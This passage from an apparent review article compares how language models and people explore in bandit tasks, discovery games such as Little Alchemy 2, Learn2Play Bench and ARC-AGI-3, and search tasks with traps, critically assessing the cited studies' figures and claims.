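Zhang and colleagues compared models with people using the human data from two experiments described above. One was Gershman's ten-round game with two machines (45 people). The other was Chakroun's 300-round game with four machines whose payouts drifted (31 men), from which they used only the placebo sessions.

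Three models without built-in reasoning, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, played each game under two different prompts. One asked only for the number of a machine, and the other invited the model to "think out loud" first. Three reasoning models also played: o3-mini at low and high reasoning effort, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off and on, and DeepSeek-R1, which always reasons. Each set-up played 300 of the two-machine games and 15 of the four-machine games.

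The models' task was similar to the one in the human experiments, but not identical. The models received the complete list of past choices and payoffs in every round, whereas the people had to keep track of payoffs themselves. The prompts also began with the statement that the model was "a real human agent", so the results may partly reflect how a model imitates a person.

The table gives the fitted inverse temperature β, the fitted uncertainty bonus φ and the average regret at the end of the game, from Zhang and colleagues. The fits include the habit term.

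| Player | β, two machines | φ, two machines | Regret, two machines | β, four machines | φ, four machines | Regret, four machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 1.1 | 11.3 | 0.17 | 0.9 | 1,509 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct answer | 0.21 | −0.3 | 13.5 | 0.09 | −8.0 | 3,599 |
| GPT-4o-mini, thinking aloud | 0.29 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 0.04 | −10.5 | 2,473 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct answer | 0.26 | −0.1 | 11.0 | 0.08 | −6.1 | 3,686 |
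| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking aloud | 0.30 | 1.7 | 15.7 | 0.10 | −2.8 | 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct answer | 0.27 | −0.2 | 10.9 | 0.14 | −4.4 | 3,089 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking aloud | 0.32 | 2.6 | 16.6 | 0.09 | −3.5 | 1,678 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 0.38 | 1.2 | 11.9 | 0.07 | −6.6 | 3,064 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.42 | 2.6 | 14.1 | 0.10 | −4.2 | 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 0.15 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 0.10 | −4.2 | 2,551 |
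| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 0.45 | 1.1 | 15.7 | 0.11 | −2.9 | 1,551 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.59 | 3.6 | 14.0 | 0.14 | −2.5 | 1,532 |
| UCB | 0.68 | 1.4 | 14.7 | 0.06 | −10.0 | 2,308 |

With two machines, the models that answered directly chose more randomly than people did. Suppose one machine looks 5 points worse than the other, the player is equally uncertain about both, and habit has no effect. With the fitted values of β, people would choose the worse-looking machine 10% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 26% and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning 32%.

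A lower β means more random exploration. Zhang and colleagues write that these models have higher levels of random exploration and put β in brackets after the phrase, which could suggest that β is higher too, but it is lower. They also report that random exploration in o3-mini at high effort falls below the human level. However, its β of 0.42 is slightly below the human 0.44, which would make it slightly more random, and the difference is within the margin of error.

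The models showed almost no directed exploration when they answered without reasoning. In most cases, reasoning raised it to the human level or higher. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose φ rose only to 0.1 when it reasoned aloud. DeepSeek-R1's exploration bonus was more than three times that of humans.

The exploitation rate, the share of rounds in which a player chooses the machine with the best average so far, is too crude to show these differences. In the two-machine game, it was 0.89 for people and between 0.84 and 0.96 for the models. DeepSeek-V3 with direct answers scored 0.91, so it chose the other machine almost as often as people did. But unlike people, it did not favour the machine it knew less about when making those choices.

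Better-directed exploration did not always reduce regret. In the ten-round game, thinking aloud raised regret from 10.9 to 16.6 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 11.0 to 15.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Ten rounds leave little time to make up the reward lost by trying the second machine. When Zhang and colleagues extended the two-machine game to 300 rounds, the models with the most reasoning had about the same regret as UCB. The exploration that looked wasteful over ten rounds was reasonable for a long game, which suggests that these models did not adjust enough to the short one.

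### When payoffs drift

In the four-machine game, every model had a negative φ, between −2.5 and −10.5, compared with 0.9 for people. More reasoning moved φ towards zero in four of the five cases where the same model was tested at two levels of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models failed to explore in a directed way.

UCB's fitted φ in this game was −10, which suggests a dislike of uncertainty, but this value should be read with caution because UCB favors machines it has tried less often. The mismatch probably arises because the fitted model assumes a player who knows that payoffs drift and so becomes less certain about machines it hasn't tried recently. UCB assumes fixed average payoffs, so it passes over machines that the fitted model treats as highly uncertain, and this produces a negative φ.

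A language model that took the averages to be fixed would get a negative φ for the same reason. The prompt mentions "uncertain rewards over time" but does not explain that the averages move. The negative values still show that the models did not go back to check machines that might have changed. People did go back, although they did not know the exact pattern of the drift either.

Changes in choices over time support this reading. People's exploitation rate stayed fairly steady over the 300 rounds, while the models' rates fluctuated and typically peaked around round 50, as UCB's did. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models and UCB commit too heavily to early leaders and adjust only after a lot of evidence that payoffs are changing. Early leads do not last in this game because every machine's average payoff tends to return to 50. The machine that starts at 80 has an expected average of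 about 63 after 50 rounds. An agent that commits to it with 250 rounds left is exploiting prematurely in the sense used here.

Reasoning cut regret in all five comparisons, often by about half. People had an average regret of 1,509. Gemini 2.0 Flash thinking aloud, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on all came within 45 points of that, well inside the margin of error. People therefore did clearly better than UCB and the models that answered directly, but not clearly better than the best models with reasoning. Those models had similar regret to people but checked neglected machines less.

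The weakest performers exploited less than people did. Over the whole game, people chose the machine with the best average in 77% of rounds, while the three models without built-in reasoning did so in 65% to 70% when they answered directly. Habit may explain part of this difference, because a player who tends to repeat the last choice can stay on a machine after another has a better average. The fitted bonus for repeating the last choice was 10.9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash with direct answers, compared with 5.5 for people.

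### How fast exploration fades

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model from the 2025 study by Ding and colleagues, which concerns how quickly exploration declines. In each round, the player gives every machine a score and takes the machine with the highest:

score = average payoff so far + ε / (k + 1)^α

Here k is the number of times the player has tried the machine, and ε is a new random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The exponent α sets how fast the noise fades. If α is 0, the noise never shrinks. After 99 tries, it falls to a tenth of its original size if α is 0.5 and to a hundredth if α is 1.

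In theory, 0.5 is the best value, because regret then grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Below 0.5, the player over-explores and keeps experimenting when there is little left to learn. Above 0.5, the player under-explores and may stay with the wrong machine for so long that regret grows almost linearly.

Most models without reasoning over-explored. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an α of about 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.29 without reasoning and 0.39 with it, the closest to the theoretical optimum. Only o3-mini clearly under-explored, with an α above 0.5.

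This can be reconciled with the earlier result that o3-mini at high effort has an uncertainty bonus of 2.6, more than twice the human value. In a ten-round game, one play of machine 1 reduces o3-mini's uncertainty about it from 10 to 3, while the uncertainty about machine 2 stays at 10. The bonus then adds about 18 points to machine 2, and habit adds 4.6 points to machine 1, so o3-mini will probably try machine 2 unless machine 1 paid more than about 15 points.

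Once o3-mini has tried both machines, it is equally uncertain about them. If it then plays the leader a second time, the other machine gains a bonus of only about 2 points, which is less than the value of habit. The bonus exceeds the value of habit only after o3-mini has played the leader seven times, and even then it must also make up for the leader's better payoffs. A large φ thus guarantees that o3-mini tries each machine once but leads to little exploration afterward, and one would expect a player who explores this way to have an α above 0.5.

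Zhang and colleagues say o3-mini fails to do the directed exploration it needs. That claim is too strong for the ten-round game, where it is sensible to settle on a machine after trying each one once. At low reasoning effort, o3-mini had almost the same regret as people. In a longer game with noisier payoffs, the same policy could lead it to make the greedy player's mistake.

The α model is also less suited to o3-mini than to a player who explores randomly. It has no uncertainty bonus or habit term, so it treats deliberate exploration as noise. It also assumes the same initial noise for every player, so an agent that is noisier throughout can get a low α even if its noise fades at a normal rate.

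### Lock-in that averages hide

A model that sticks to one option within each run can look balanced when its choices are averaged across runs. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets, X and Y, for 100 rounds. They ran each condition 200 times and allowed only one-token answers, which ruled out written reasoning.

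In one condition, both planets gave a reward a quarter of the time. At one sampling setting, DeepSeek chose planet X in half of all rounds, as an unbiased player would. But the standard deviation of that share across runs was 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5, which occurs when half of the runs always choose X and the other half never do. People in an earlier experiment had almost the same average, 0.49, but a standard deviation of only 0.18. At the least random setting, each model chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of its runs. DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after only 3% of unrewarded trips.

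The planets were equally good, so staying with one did not lower the models' expected reward. But the models had no way of knowing that. When many rounds remain and the current planet gives no reward three times out of four, trying the other one properly is worthwhile in expectation. Staying was therefore still premature exploitation.

The other condition is less informative. Planet X gave a reward 75% of the time and planet Y 25%. At the least random setting, the models chose X in at least 95% of rounds. GPT-4.1 and Gemini came within two rewards of the 75 expected from always choosing X, though Wang and colleagues fault the models for rarely re-checking Y. The models also nearly always visited X first, so a test with Y as the better planet would have shown whether they recover from a poor start.

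Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model to these choices and found slow learning and an inverse temperature near the model's maximum. Zhang and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, random choice, in language models without reasoning, but the two studies' inverse temperatures are not comparable because their rewards are in different units. Wang and colleagues' learning model also has no habit term, so it can account for constant repetition only as strict adherence to estimated value.

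*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that made it possible to observe recovery from a poor start. An agent assigned each of 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to one of two peers. Peer A answered correctly with probability 0.6 and peer B with probability 0.5. The prompt included each peer's record so far. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 runs.

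In many runs, all three models picked one peer, sometimes the worse one, within the first few rounds and used it almost exclusively from then on. UCB mostly moved towards peer A but kept trying B. An agent that chooses A every time in half of its runs and never in the other half averages 25 choices of A out of 50, the same as an agent that alternates, so telling them apart requires looking at the distribution across runs.

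An agent that explored well could still settle on the worse peer, because the peers are so similar that even after 25 questions each, the better one would be ahead only about three times out of four. An agent that settles on the worse peer also loses at most five correct answers per run on average. The stronger evidence of poor exploration is that the agents committed early, before the records could justify a preference. Choi and colleagues conclude that insufficient exploration is a structural limitation of current agents. Three models in a game without human players are limited evidence for so general a claim, though one of them is GPT-5, which suggests that the problem is not confined to weak models.

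Runs of the same model can follow similar policies and still lock onto different options because of chance in the first few rounds. These runs are much more alike than people are. In the two-machine game, the fitted uncertainty bonus had a standard deviation of 0.85 across people, but at most 0.5 across runs of any one model and often about 0.1.

In tasks where players learn from payoffs they have experienced, *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that models resemble people on average. But the models appear to learn differently, responding almost entirely to the last few payoffs, which would make their choices depend heavily on recent luck.

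### The effect of names and signs

Unlike UCB, language models are influenced by what the arms are called. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested this with OLMo 3.1 32B, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using ten runs per condition. The three arms paid 75, 50 and 25 on average, with no noise in many of the games.

When the arms had random strings as names, Qwen3 and Gemini did about as well as UCB1. Their regret was 0.15 or 0.16 on a scale where 1 means choosing the worst arm in every round. OLMo did worse, at 0.29 to 0.47. The team then named the arms "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". When these names were accurate, Qwen3 and OLMo went almost straight to the best arm, and their regret was close to zero, far below UCB1's.

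When the team swapped the names of the best and worst arms, Qwen3's regret rose to 0.71–0.90 and OLMo's to 0.79–1.00. In the worst case, OLMo stayed with the worst arm for the whole game. The swapped names affected Gemini much less. Its regret was at most 0.27, though it reached 0.56 on a clothing task with misleading item descriptions.

Starting with the arm called "Highest" is reasonable, since its name is evidence about it. But it is a mistake to rely on the name for the rest of the game when trying another arm once would show that it gives a higher reward. Ye and colleagues describe this narrower kind of premature exploitation, in which an agent acts on prior knowledge without testing it. Warning the models that names may mislead and instructing them to explore made them try more arms. This usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and increased it when they were accurate.

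The sign of the payoffs also affected exploration. When Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every payoff, so that the best arm paid −25 and the worst −75, the models generally explored much more, although the differences between the arms were the same. A player who expects an untried arm to pay about zero would behave this way, because untried arms would look better than any arm that had produced a loss and worse than any that had produced a gain.

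This may help explain why models did worse in the drifting game than in the two-machine game. The two-machine payoffs were centred on zero, so losses were common, while the drifting payoffs were centred on 50. This is only a possibility, because the games differ in several other ways and Austin and colleagues tested different models. Shifting all payoffs in the drifting game below zero would test this explanation.

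### Why more exploration is not enough

Zhang and colleagues ran the models without built-in reasoning at low, default and high sampling temperatures and found no systematic change in β, φ or habit in either game. Raising the temperature is the most direct way to make a model's choices more varied, which should help if the models simply explored too little.

More extreme settings changed behaviour but made performance worse. When Wang and colleagues raised Gemini's temperature to 2, it chose the better planet 65% of the time, down from 98%, and its rewards fell from 74 to 50. They attribute the drop to invalid replies, but only about 2% of replies were invalid, too few to account for it.

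Krishnamurthy and colleagues also added randomness by asking GPT-4 for a probability for each button and drawing the choice from those probabilities. This eliminated suffix failures, but the extra exploration did not depend on what GPT-4 had already learned, so GPT-4 kept pressing all five buttons at similar rates and earned much less than the standard algorithms over 200 rounds.

Models are better at suggesting what to try. In addition to testing exploitation, Harris and Slivkins asked models to propose a short list of candidates from a very large set, then let UCB1 choose among them for 1,000 rounds. On a movie recommendation task, ten movies proposed by the small model Mistral-7B earned 735 points, compared with 570 for ten random movies. This is a different kind of exploration, because the model proposes all its candidates in a single step and never has to decide when to stop trying alternatives.

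*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) combined both demands in a simulated protein laboratory and included newer models. An agent had 60 noisy measurements to search 160,000 candidates, each a four-letter string. It could use each measurement to test a new candidate or re-test an old one, and it was scored only on the true quality of its final pick. The models ran with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum.

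Karim and Keon wrote simple search rules for comparison. On an artificial set of candidates, the two rules that had no inside information spent 24% and 38% of their measurements on re-tests. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash spent between 75% and 94%, GPT-6.1 Sol spent 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro spent 14%. All five models ended with a worse pick than the simpler of these two rules, but that rule had an advantage over the models because Karim and Keon had tuned it after the fact.

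The causes differed between models. The three that re-tested most still spent at least half of their measurements on re-tests when every reading was exact, so they were not mainly guarding against noise. Giving them a summary of their readings hardly changed their behaviour, but a list of untried candidates reduced re-testing in all three. On data from a real protein, DeepSeek V3.1 measured an average of only 2.4 different candidates per campaign without the list. With the list, its final picks came much closer to those of the simple rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored the artificial set about as well as that rule but often chose its winner because of a single lucky reading.

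Across the bandit experiments, exploring in the wrong way is a more general fault than exploring too little. Some models explore too little, especially when they answer without reasoning and an early success or a promising name leads them to favour one option. Others depart from the leading option at least as often as people do, but without favouring the options they know least about. Reasoning often helps, but a stated plan to explore does not guarantee exploration. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), the strength of that intention did not correlate with how novel the models' choices were. The remedy depends on the fault. DeepSeek V3.1 needed something new to try, whereas an instruction to explore more would probably have left Gemini 3.1 Pro with even fewer measurements for checking its favourites.

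## People and agents in games with unknown rules

Players in a bandit task know their options from the start, but in many other games players must also discover which actions do anything, how objects affect one another and sometimes what counts as winning. The optimal way to play such a game is unknown, so researchers compare agents with people, and the results depend a lot on which people they choose.

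### Little Alchemy 2

Players of the video game Little Alchemy 2 start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine them two at a time to try to make new elements. Water and fire make steam, for example. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything, about one in 75. All ten pairs of the starting elements work, but successful pairs become rarer as the player's collection grows.

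Exploitation in the bandit sense barely exists here, because a pair always gives the same result and repeating it brings no reward or information. Players can still be short-sighted if they choose pairs that will probably work now and neglect elements that would make many further combinations possible. For example, the element "human" leads to 83 new elements, while "alien" leads to only one.

Psychologists call the value of opening up further possibilities *empowerment*. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, took their estimates of it from a 2023 study of the same game by Brändle and colleagues, who trained a neural network to predict which elements combine and what they make. The empowerment of a pair is

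E(A, B) = P(A and B combine) × Σᵢ P(the result is i) × E(i)

where E(i) is the empowerment of element i. Suppose, for simplicity, that E(i) is the number of new elements that i leads to. A pair with a 10% chance of making "human" then scores 8.3, while a pair with a 90% chance of making "alien" scores 0.9. A player who only wants the next success would choose the second pair.

Pan and colleagues also gave each element an uncertainty score, √(log T / (t + 1)), where T is the number of trials and t is the number of times the player has used that element. The score resembles the margin in UCB, but on its own it is a poor guide to the game because a rarely used element scores highly even if it combines with almost nothing.

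The 29,493 human players found 42 elements on average within 500 trials. In runs of 500 trials, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 found 177 elements, GPT-4o found 35, the larger version of Llama 3.1 found 25, and the smaller version found 9.

These averages come from different amounts of play. The people made 159 attempts each on average, and nine in ten of them made fewer than 500. GPT-4o made about three times as many attempts as people did on average but found fewer elements. The difference in attempts also makes o1's lead over people look larger than it is. o1 may also have memorized some combinations, since fans have published lists of them online.

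Pan and colleagues examined what guided the choices with a regression that used an element's uncertainty and empowerment to predict whether a player would pick it. People gave weight to both. The models without long reasoning relied mainly on uncertainty and gave almost no weight to empowerment, while o1 weighted both more heavily than people did. Raising the sampling temperature increased the weight on uncertainty but had no detectable effect on the weight on empowerment. At higher temperatures, the models repeated fewer old pairs, but most of the new pairs they tried failed.

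This finding may be compatible with the bandit results, even though models that answered directly in those tasks showed almost no directed exploration. An element that a player has just discovered has never been part of a pair, so its uncertainty score is high. A model that tries out whatever it made last would therefore appear to seek uncertainty, even if its choices don't depend on uncertainty.

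### Do models decide too fast?

The claim that models "think too fast" rests on measurements inside the larger Llama model, which has 80 layers, each processing the output of the one before. Pan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a layer's activity into separate features, and looked for the features that best tracked uncertainty and empowerment. The best feature for uncertainty was in layer 2, with a correlation of 0.73, and the best for empowerment was in layer 72, with a correlation of 0.55. The feature that best predicted the model's choice was in layer 1. Pan and colleagues infer that the model may settle on a choice before it has processed empowerment.

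This inference is weak. The model's answer depends on all 80 layers, so a feature in layer 1 can predict the choice even if the model has not yet made it. An early layer might only register how often an element appears in the list of past trials. One of the team's own tests is also evidence against the inference. When they switched off the empowerment feature in layer 72, the model's choices depended on empowerment even less than before, which could not happen if the model had already decided seventy layers earlier. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the cause remains unclear.

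Comparing whole models gives better evidence. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length as o1 does, came close to the human average. In the published version of the paper, Pan and colleagues add that GPT-4o's reasoning was much quicker and less detailed than DeepSeek-R1's. On one trial, with 48 elements discovered, DeepSeek-R1 reviewed dozens of earlier attempts, identified "city" and "water" as an untried pair, and predicted that they might make a port or harbour, but the pair failed. DeepSeek-R1 repeated fewer old pairs than the models without long reasoning, but more of its new pairs failed than people's or o1's did. Long reasoning seems to have reduced its repetition more than it improved its guesses.

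Prompting for more thought had a less certain effect. Pan and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step, check its past attempts and look for versatile elements. It then found 43 elements, about as many as the average person, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

### Learn2Play Bench

The recipes in Little Alchemy 2 mostly follow common sense, and a model may have seen them in training. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 text games whose rules players are unlikely to guess. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but hard work does not. The player reads a description, picks an action from a list, sees what happens and gets a score at the end. Most games allow five attempts, and the five hardest, which together carry half of the total weight, allow ten. Scores are put on a common scale, where 100 is the best possible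 or best known score.

Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. They could not use code or AI tools, and they received a fee plus a bonus for the highest scores. Each agent played every game three times, with no memory of its other runs. Most models ran in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Li and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness.

| Player | Peak score | Average over all attempts |
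|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| Best three students in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 |

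For the first row, which Li and colleagues emphasize, they picked the student with the highest peak in each game. No single student earned that score, and it can combine the best games of up to 20 people. The agents' figures average all three runs, with no such selection. The mean over all students, reported in an appendix, is 43.6. Of the 31 combinations of model and harness or memory method that the team tested, 30 scored higher. Even Opus 5 with no memory of its earlier attempts reached 53.4.

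Picking the best of many players also selects for luck. Suppose 25 equally skilled people play a game, and luck alone gives their peak scores a standard deviation of 21 points. On average, the best of them will score about 41 points above the group mean, the same as the gap in the table between the best students and all students. Skill surely accounts for some of the real gap, but we can't tell how much from the gap alone.

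Taking only the best result would also make an agent look better. In GemForge, a game about making gems, the best student scored 99.9. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 72.6 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 45. With that average and spread, at least one of the three runs must have scored about 99, so Gemini's best run nearly matched the best student's.

Some students apparently completed only one attempt at a game, which gave them fewer chances to reach a high peak. The average over all students might have been higher than 43.6 if they had all used every attempt.

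### Do people vary their strategies more?

Li and colleagues suggest that the best students led because they explored more broadly. To test this, they took the ten games in which nothing changes between attempts and compared the actions in each attempt with those in the next. They measured similarity as twice the number of matching actions divided by the total number of actions in the two attempts. Similarity averaged 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents. After an attempt that scored lower than the one before, people reached a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, and agents 22%.

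The second difference is weak evidence, because chance could easily produce a gap as large as the one between 13 of 39 cases and 52 of 238. Also, the people in this comparison are the three students with the highest peaks in each game. Choosing players by their peaks favours those who set new personal bests, so the selection may account for part of the 33%.

The agents in both comparisons are also unrepresentative. All of them used Opus 5 with one of six methods for handling past experience, and none ran in OpenCode or Claude Code, where Opus 5 did better. One of the six methods discards everything after each attempt. Including it probably raises the similarity for agents, because an agent that has forgotten its last attempt has no reason to do anything different. Some repetition is also sensible, since a player improving a route through a dungeon should keep the parts that work.

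Two runs of GemForge show how an agent can stop exploring too early. In this game, players fuse ingredients into gems and then fuse gems into more valuable ones. In the first run, Opus 5 in OpenCode saw one fusion fail, wrote "never combine tier-3 gems" and treated its list of recipes as complete. It then kept repeating a plan worth 426 points, although 791 are possible. In the second run, Opus 5 used EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's prompt between attempts. The agent tried a single fusion of gems, jade with opal, and got worthless slag. By the fifth attempt, its prompt ruled out whole classes of fusion that it had never tested, and its score had stayed at 83 for three attempts.

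An agent that stops testing like this with several attempts left is exploiting prematurely, because a failed test loses some points in one attempt, while a new recipe earns points in every later one. Both agents also formed a false belief by turning one failure into a general rule. As in the hot-stove effect, the belief then kept them from running tests that could have corrected it. Li and colleagues present the cases as possible mechanisms and do not estimate how common they are.

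### Harness, memory and continued testing

The same model can behave differently in another harness. In GemForge, Opus 5 averaged a peak of 32.1 in OpenCode and 93.9 in Claude Code. Across all games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0 in OpenCode and 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Li and colleagues attribute such gains to companies training models in their own harnesses and to harness designs that suit the models. Whatever the cause, the lock-in in the first GemForge run cannot be a fixed property of Opus 5.

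The evidence on memory is more mixed than the team's summary implies. With Kimi K3, keeping full records of earlier attempts gave a higher average peak (63.3) than any of the methods that condense experience into lessons, rules or workflows (56.1 to 62.4). With Opus 5, the condensing methods EvoTest (66.1) and Reflexion (64.8) both beat full records (60.9). A full record lets an agent go back and notice that only one fusion ever failed, but these scores don't show that condensing memories generally makes agents settle too early.

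Agents did better than the best students in games that required long plans or exact calculation. In Model Auditor, the player sends test inputs to a hidden machine and then has to predict its outputs. Opus 5 wrote programs to work out the machine's rule, an option the students did not have. The two students with the highest peak scores also stopped testing in later attempts. One ran 40, 17, 17, 1 and 0 tests over the five attempts, and the other ran 17, 40, 0, 0 and 0. The record does not include their reasons, which may have been confidence or fatigue. Since agents outscored the best student in this game, more testing might well have raised these two students' scores.

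More testing is not always better, however. In SynergyCorp, each attempt brings new bosses whom the player has to please within 30 actions. In one late attempt, Opus 5 had already learned to predict a boss's preferred actions from the objects on the boss's desk, so it needed less testing and got the full score of 137. Claude Sonnet 5 tested every new boss from scratch and scored 67.

### Opening boxes without finding the rule

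A player can score well without finding the rule. In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 100 children aged 7 to 10 had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. The experimenters had told the children that keys open boxes of the same colour, but this was true only of the red box. The actual rule was that the number on the key had to match the number of shapes on the box, and even the right key sometimes failed. Two-thirds of the children opened every box, but only 15% then applied the true rule to new boxes.

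Children often retried a key immediately after it failed. This can be the best move, because even the right key sometimes fails. Suppose the right key works 70% of the time, and a child gives one key a 50% chance of being right. After one failure, that chance falls to 23%. If the child considers the other 12 keys equally likely, each has a chance of only 6%, so the failed key is still the best bet. An observer who assumed the right key always worked would wrongly conclude the child was stuck.

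Qin and colleagues could reproduce both how quickly children opened boxes and which rules they ended up with only when their model treated failures as uncertain evidence and also generated new hypotheses along the way. The children's task was to open the boxes, and knowing the rule would have helped them further only if more boxes followed, so those who missed it did not necessarily settle too early.

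The study also used language models to write candidate rules as short programs, and a separate algorithm chose which key to try next. GPT-5.2 could complete the task with one candidate rule at a time, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 worked with ten. Because the algorithm chose the keys, these results show that the models can propose and revise rules, but not that they explore as children do.

### ARC-AGI-3

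*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents 135 visual puzzle games without instructions or a stated goal. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine more rules.

The score depends on the number of actions, not on time spent thinking. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a* actions, the level score is (*h*/*a*)², with a cap for agents that need far fewer actions than people. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. An agent therefore loses points for aimless testing as well as for settling on a wrong idea of the goal.

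Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that somebody solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. The baseline for a level is the middle player among those who completed it, or the slower of the two middle players if their number is even. This is the sixth-best of the ten players if everyone completes the level, but the second-best if only two do. The baseline is therefore closer to the top players on harder levels, although it is much less selective than the best-student row in Learn2Play Bench.

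When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the next two models. ARC Prize attributed the gap partly to limits in how models explore and revise hypotheses. Later results make it possible to check that explanation.

Much of the problem was memory. The original harness carried the model's latest reply into the next turn, but not its hidden reasoning. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and condensed long histories instead of dropping them. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

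In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that lets the model keep notes and 99.9% with one that also preserves its reasoning between calls, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the second kind of harness. The best agents thus match the median human finisher in games they have never seen. They may still settle on wrong ideas too early, but if so, they no longer waste more actions this way than people waste through their own mistakes.

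The visual format may also have held back earlier models. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated five ARC-AGI-3 games in text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the original benchmark, cleared every level, and people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps. These were only five games, and the text versions could not reproduce all of their spatial logic. The foundation had argued that perception was not the obstacle, because a specially built harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. However, that harness let the model process screens with code, which could make up for poor perception.

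Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) tested the role of exploration more directly in *OPINE-World*. In their system, a language model writes a program that predicts how the game responds, then revises the program when a prediction fails. The system also tallies what each action has done to each type of object, and directs the agent towards combinations of action and object type that it has rarely tried or that have given mixed results. This is a form of directed exploration used to learn the game's rules instead of its payoffs.

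On the 25 public games, the system raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 1.5% to 78.4%. Without the tally, which directed exploration, the score was about 20 percentage points lower, so roughly three-quarters of the improvement remained.

These sizes may not carry over to harder games. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that crude methods, such as repeating a single action, can win all 25 public games. An agent that explored before it planned solved four of them, while one that did not explore scored zero. The paper concludes that the public games can show that exploration makes a difference but cannot measure how much.

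### Typical players and top players

Whether agents explore worse than people depends on when the models were released and which people they are compared with. In Little Alchemy 2, the 2024 models without long reasoning explored worse than the average player, but o1 did not. The average student's scores in Learn2Play Bench also do not fit the claim that agents explore worse.

It is harder to tell whether top players still explore better than agents. The best students lead Opus 5 in Claude Code by 2.5 points on peak scores, but that lead could come entirely from selecting the students who scored best. A fairer test would pick the best students by their results in half of the games and compare them with agents in the other half, so that lucky peaks in the first half wouldn't count.

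Scores also don't show how much of a player's effort goes into exploring. The ARC Prize Foundation suggests measuring this for people by taking the fewest actions anyone needed on a first encounter and subtracting the number needed by someone who already knows the rules. The difference estimates how many actions went into learning the game. Doing the same subtraction for agents, level by level, would show whether they use fewer actions to learn than people do and whether that hurts their later performance.

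## Agents against simple search rules

Researchers who build a search task know where its best solution is. They can measure how early an agent settles on a solution by comparing it with a search program a few lines long, or by checking how much of the environment it discovered. The tests in this section had no human players, so they can show that an agent searched badly but not that people would have searched better.

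### Three tasks with traps

JafariRaviz and colleagues gave language models between 36 and 60 queries in each of three tasks. They scored each model by the best result it found, as a share of the best possible result. Each task contains a trap, a mediocre solution that is easy to find early.

In HillSearch, the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve. With each query, it picks a number between 0 and 10 and learns the curve's height there. In the main version, seven broad hills have heights of 1 to 5, and one narrow peak of height 20 sits almost on top of the lowest hill. An agent that settles on a broad hill reaches at most about a quarter of the maximum height. The simple rule for this task uses 80% of its queries on points spread across the whole range and the rest close to the best point so far.

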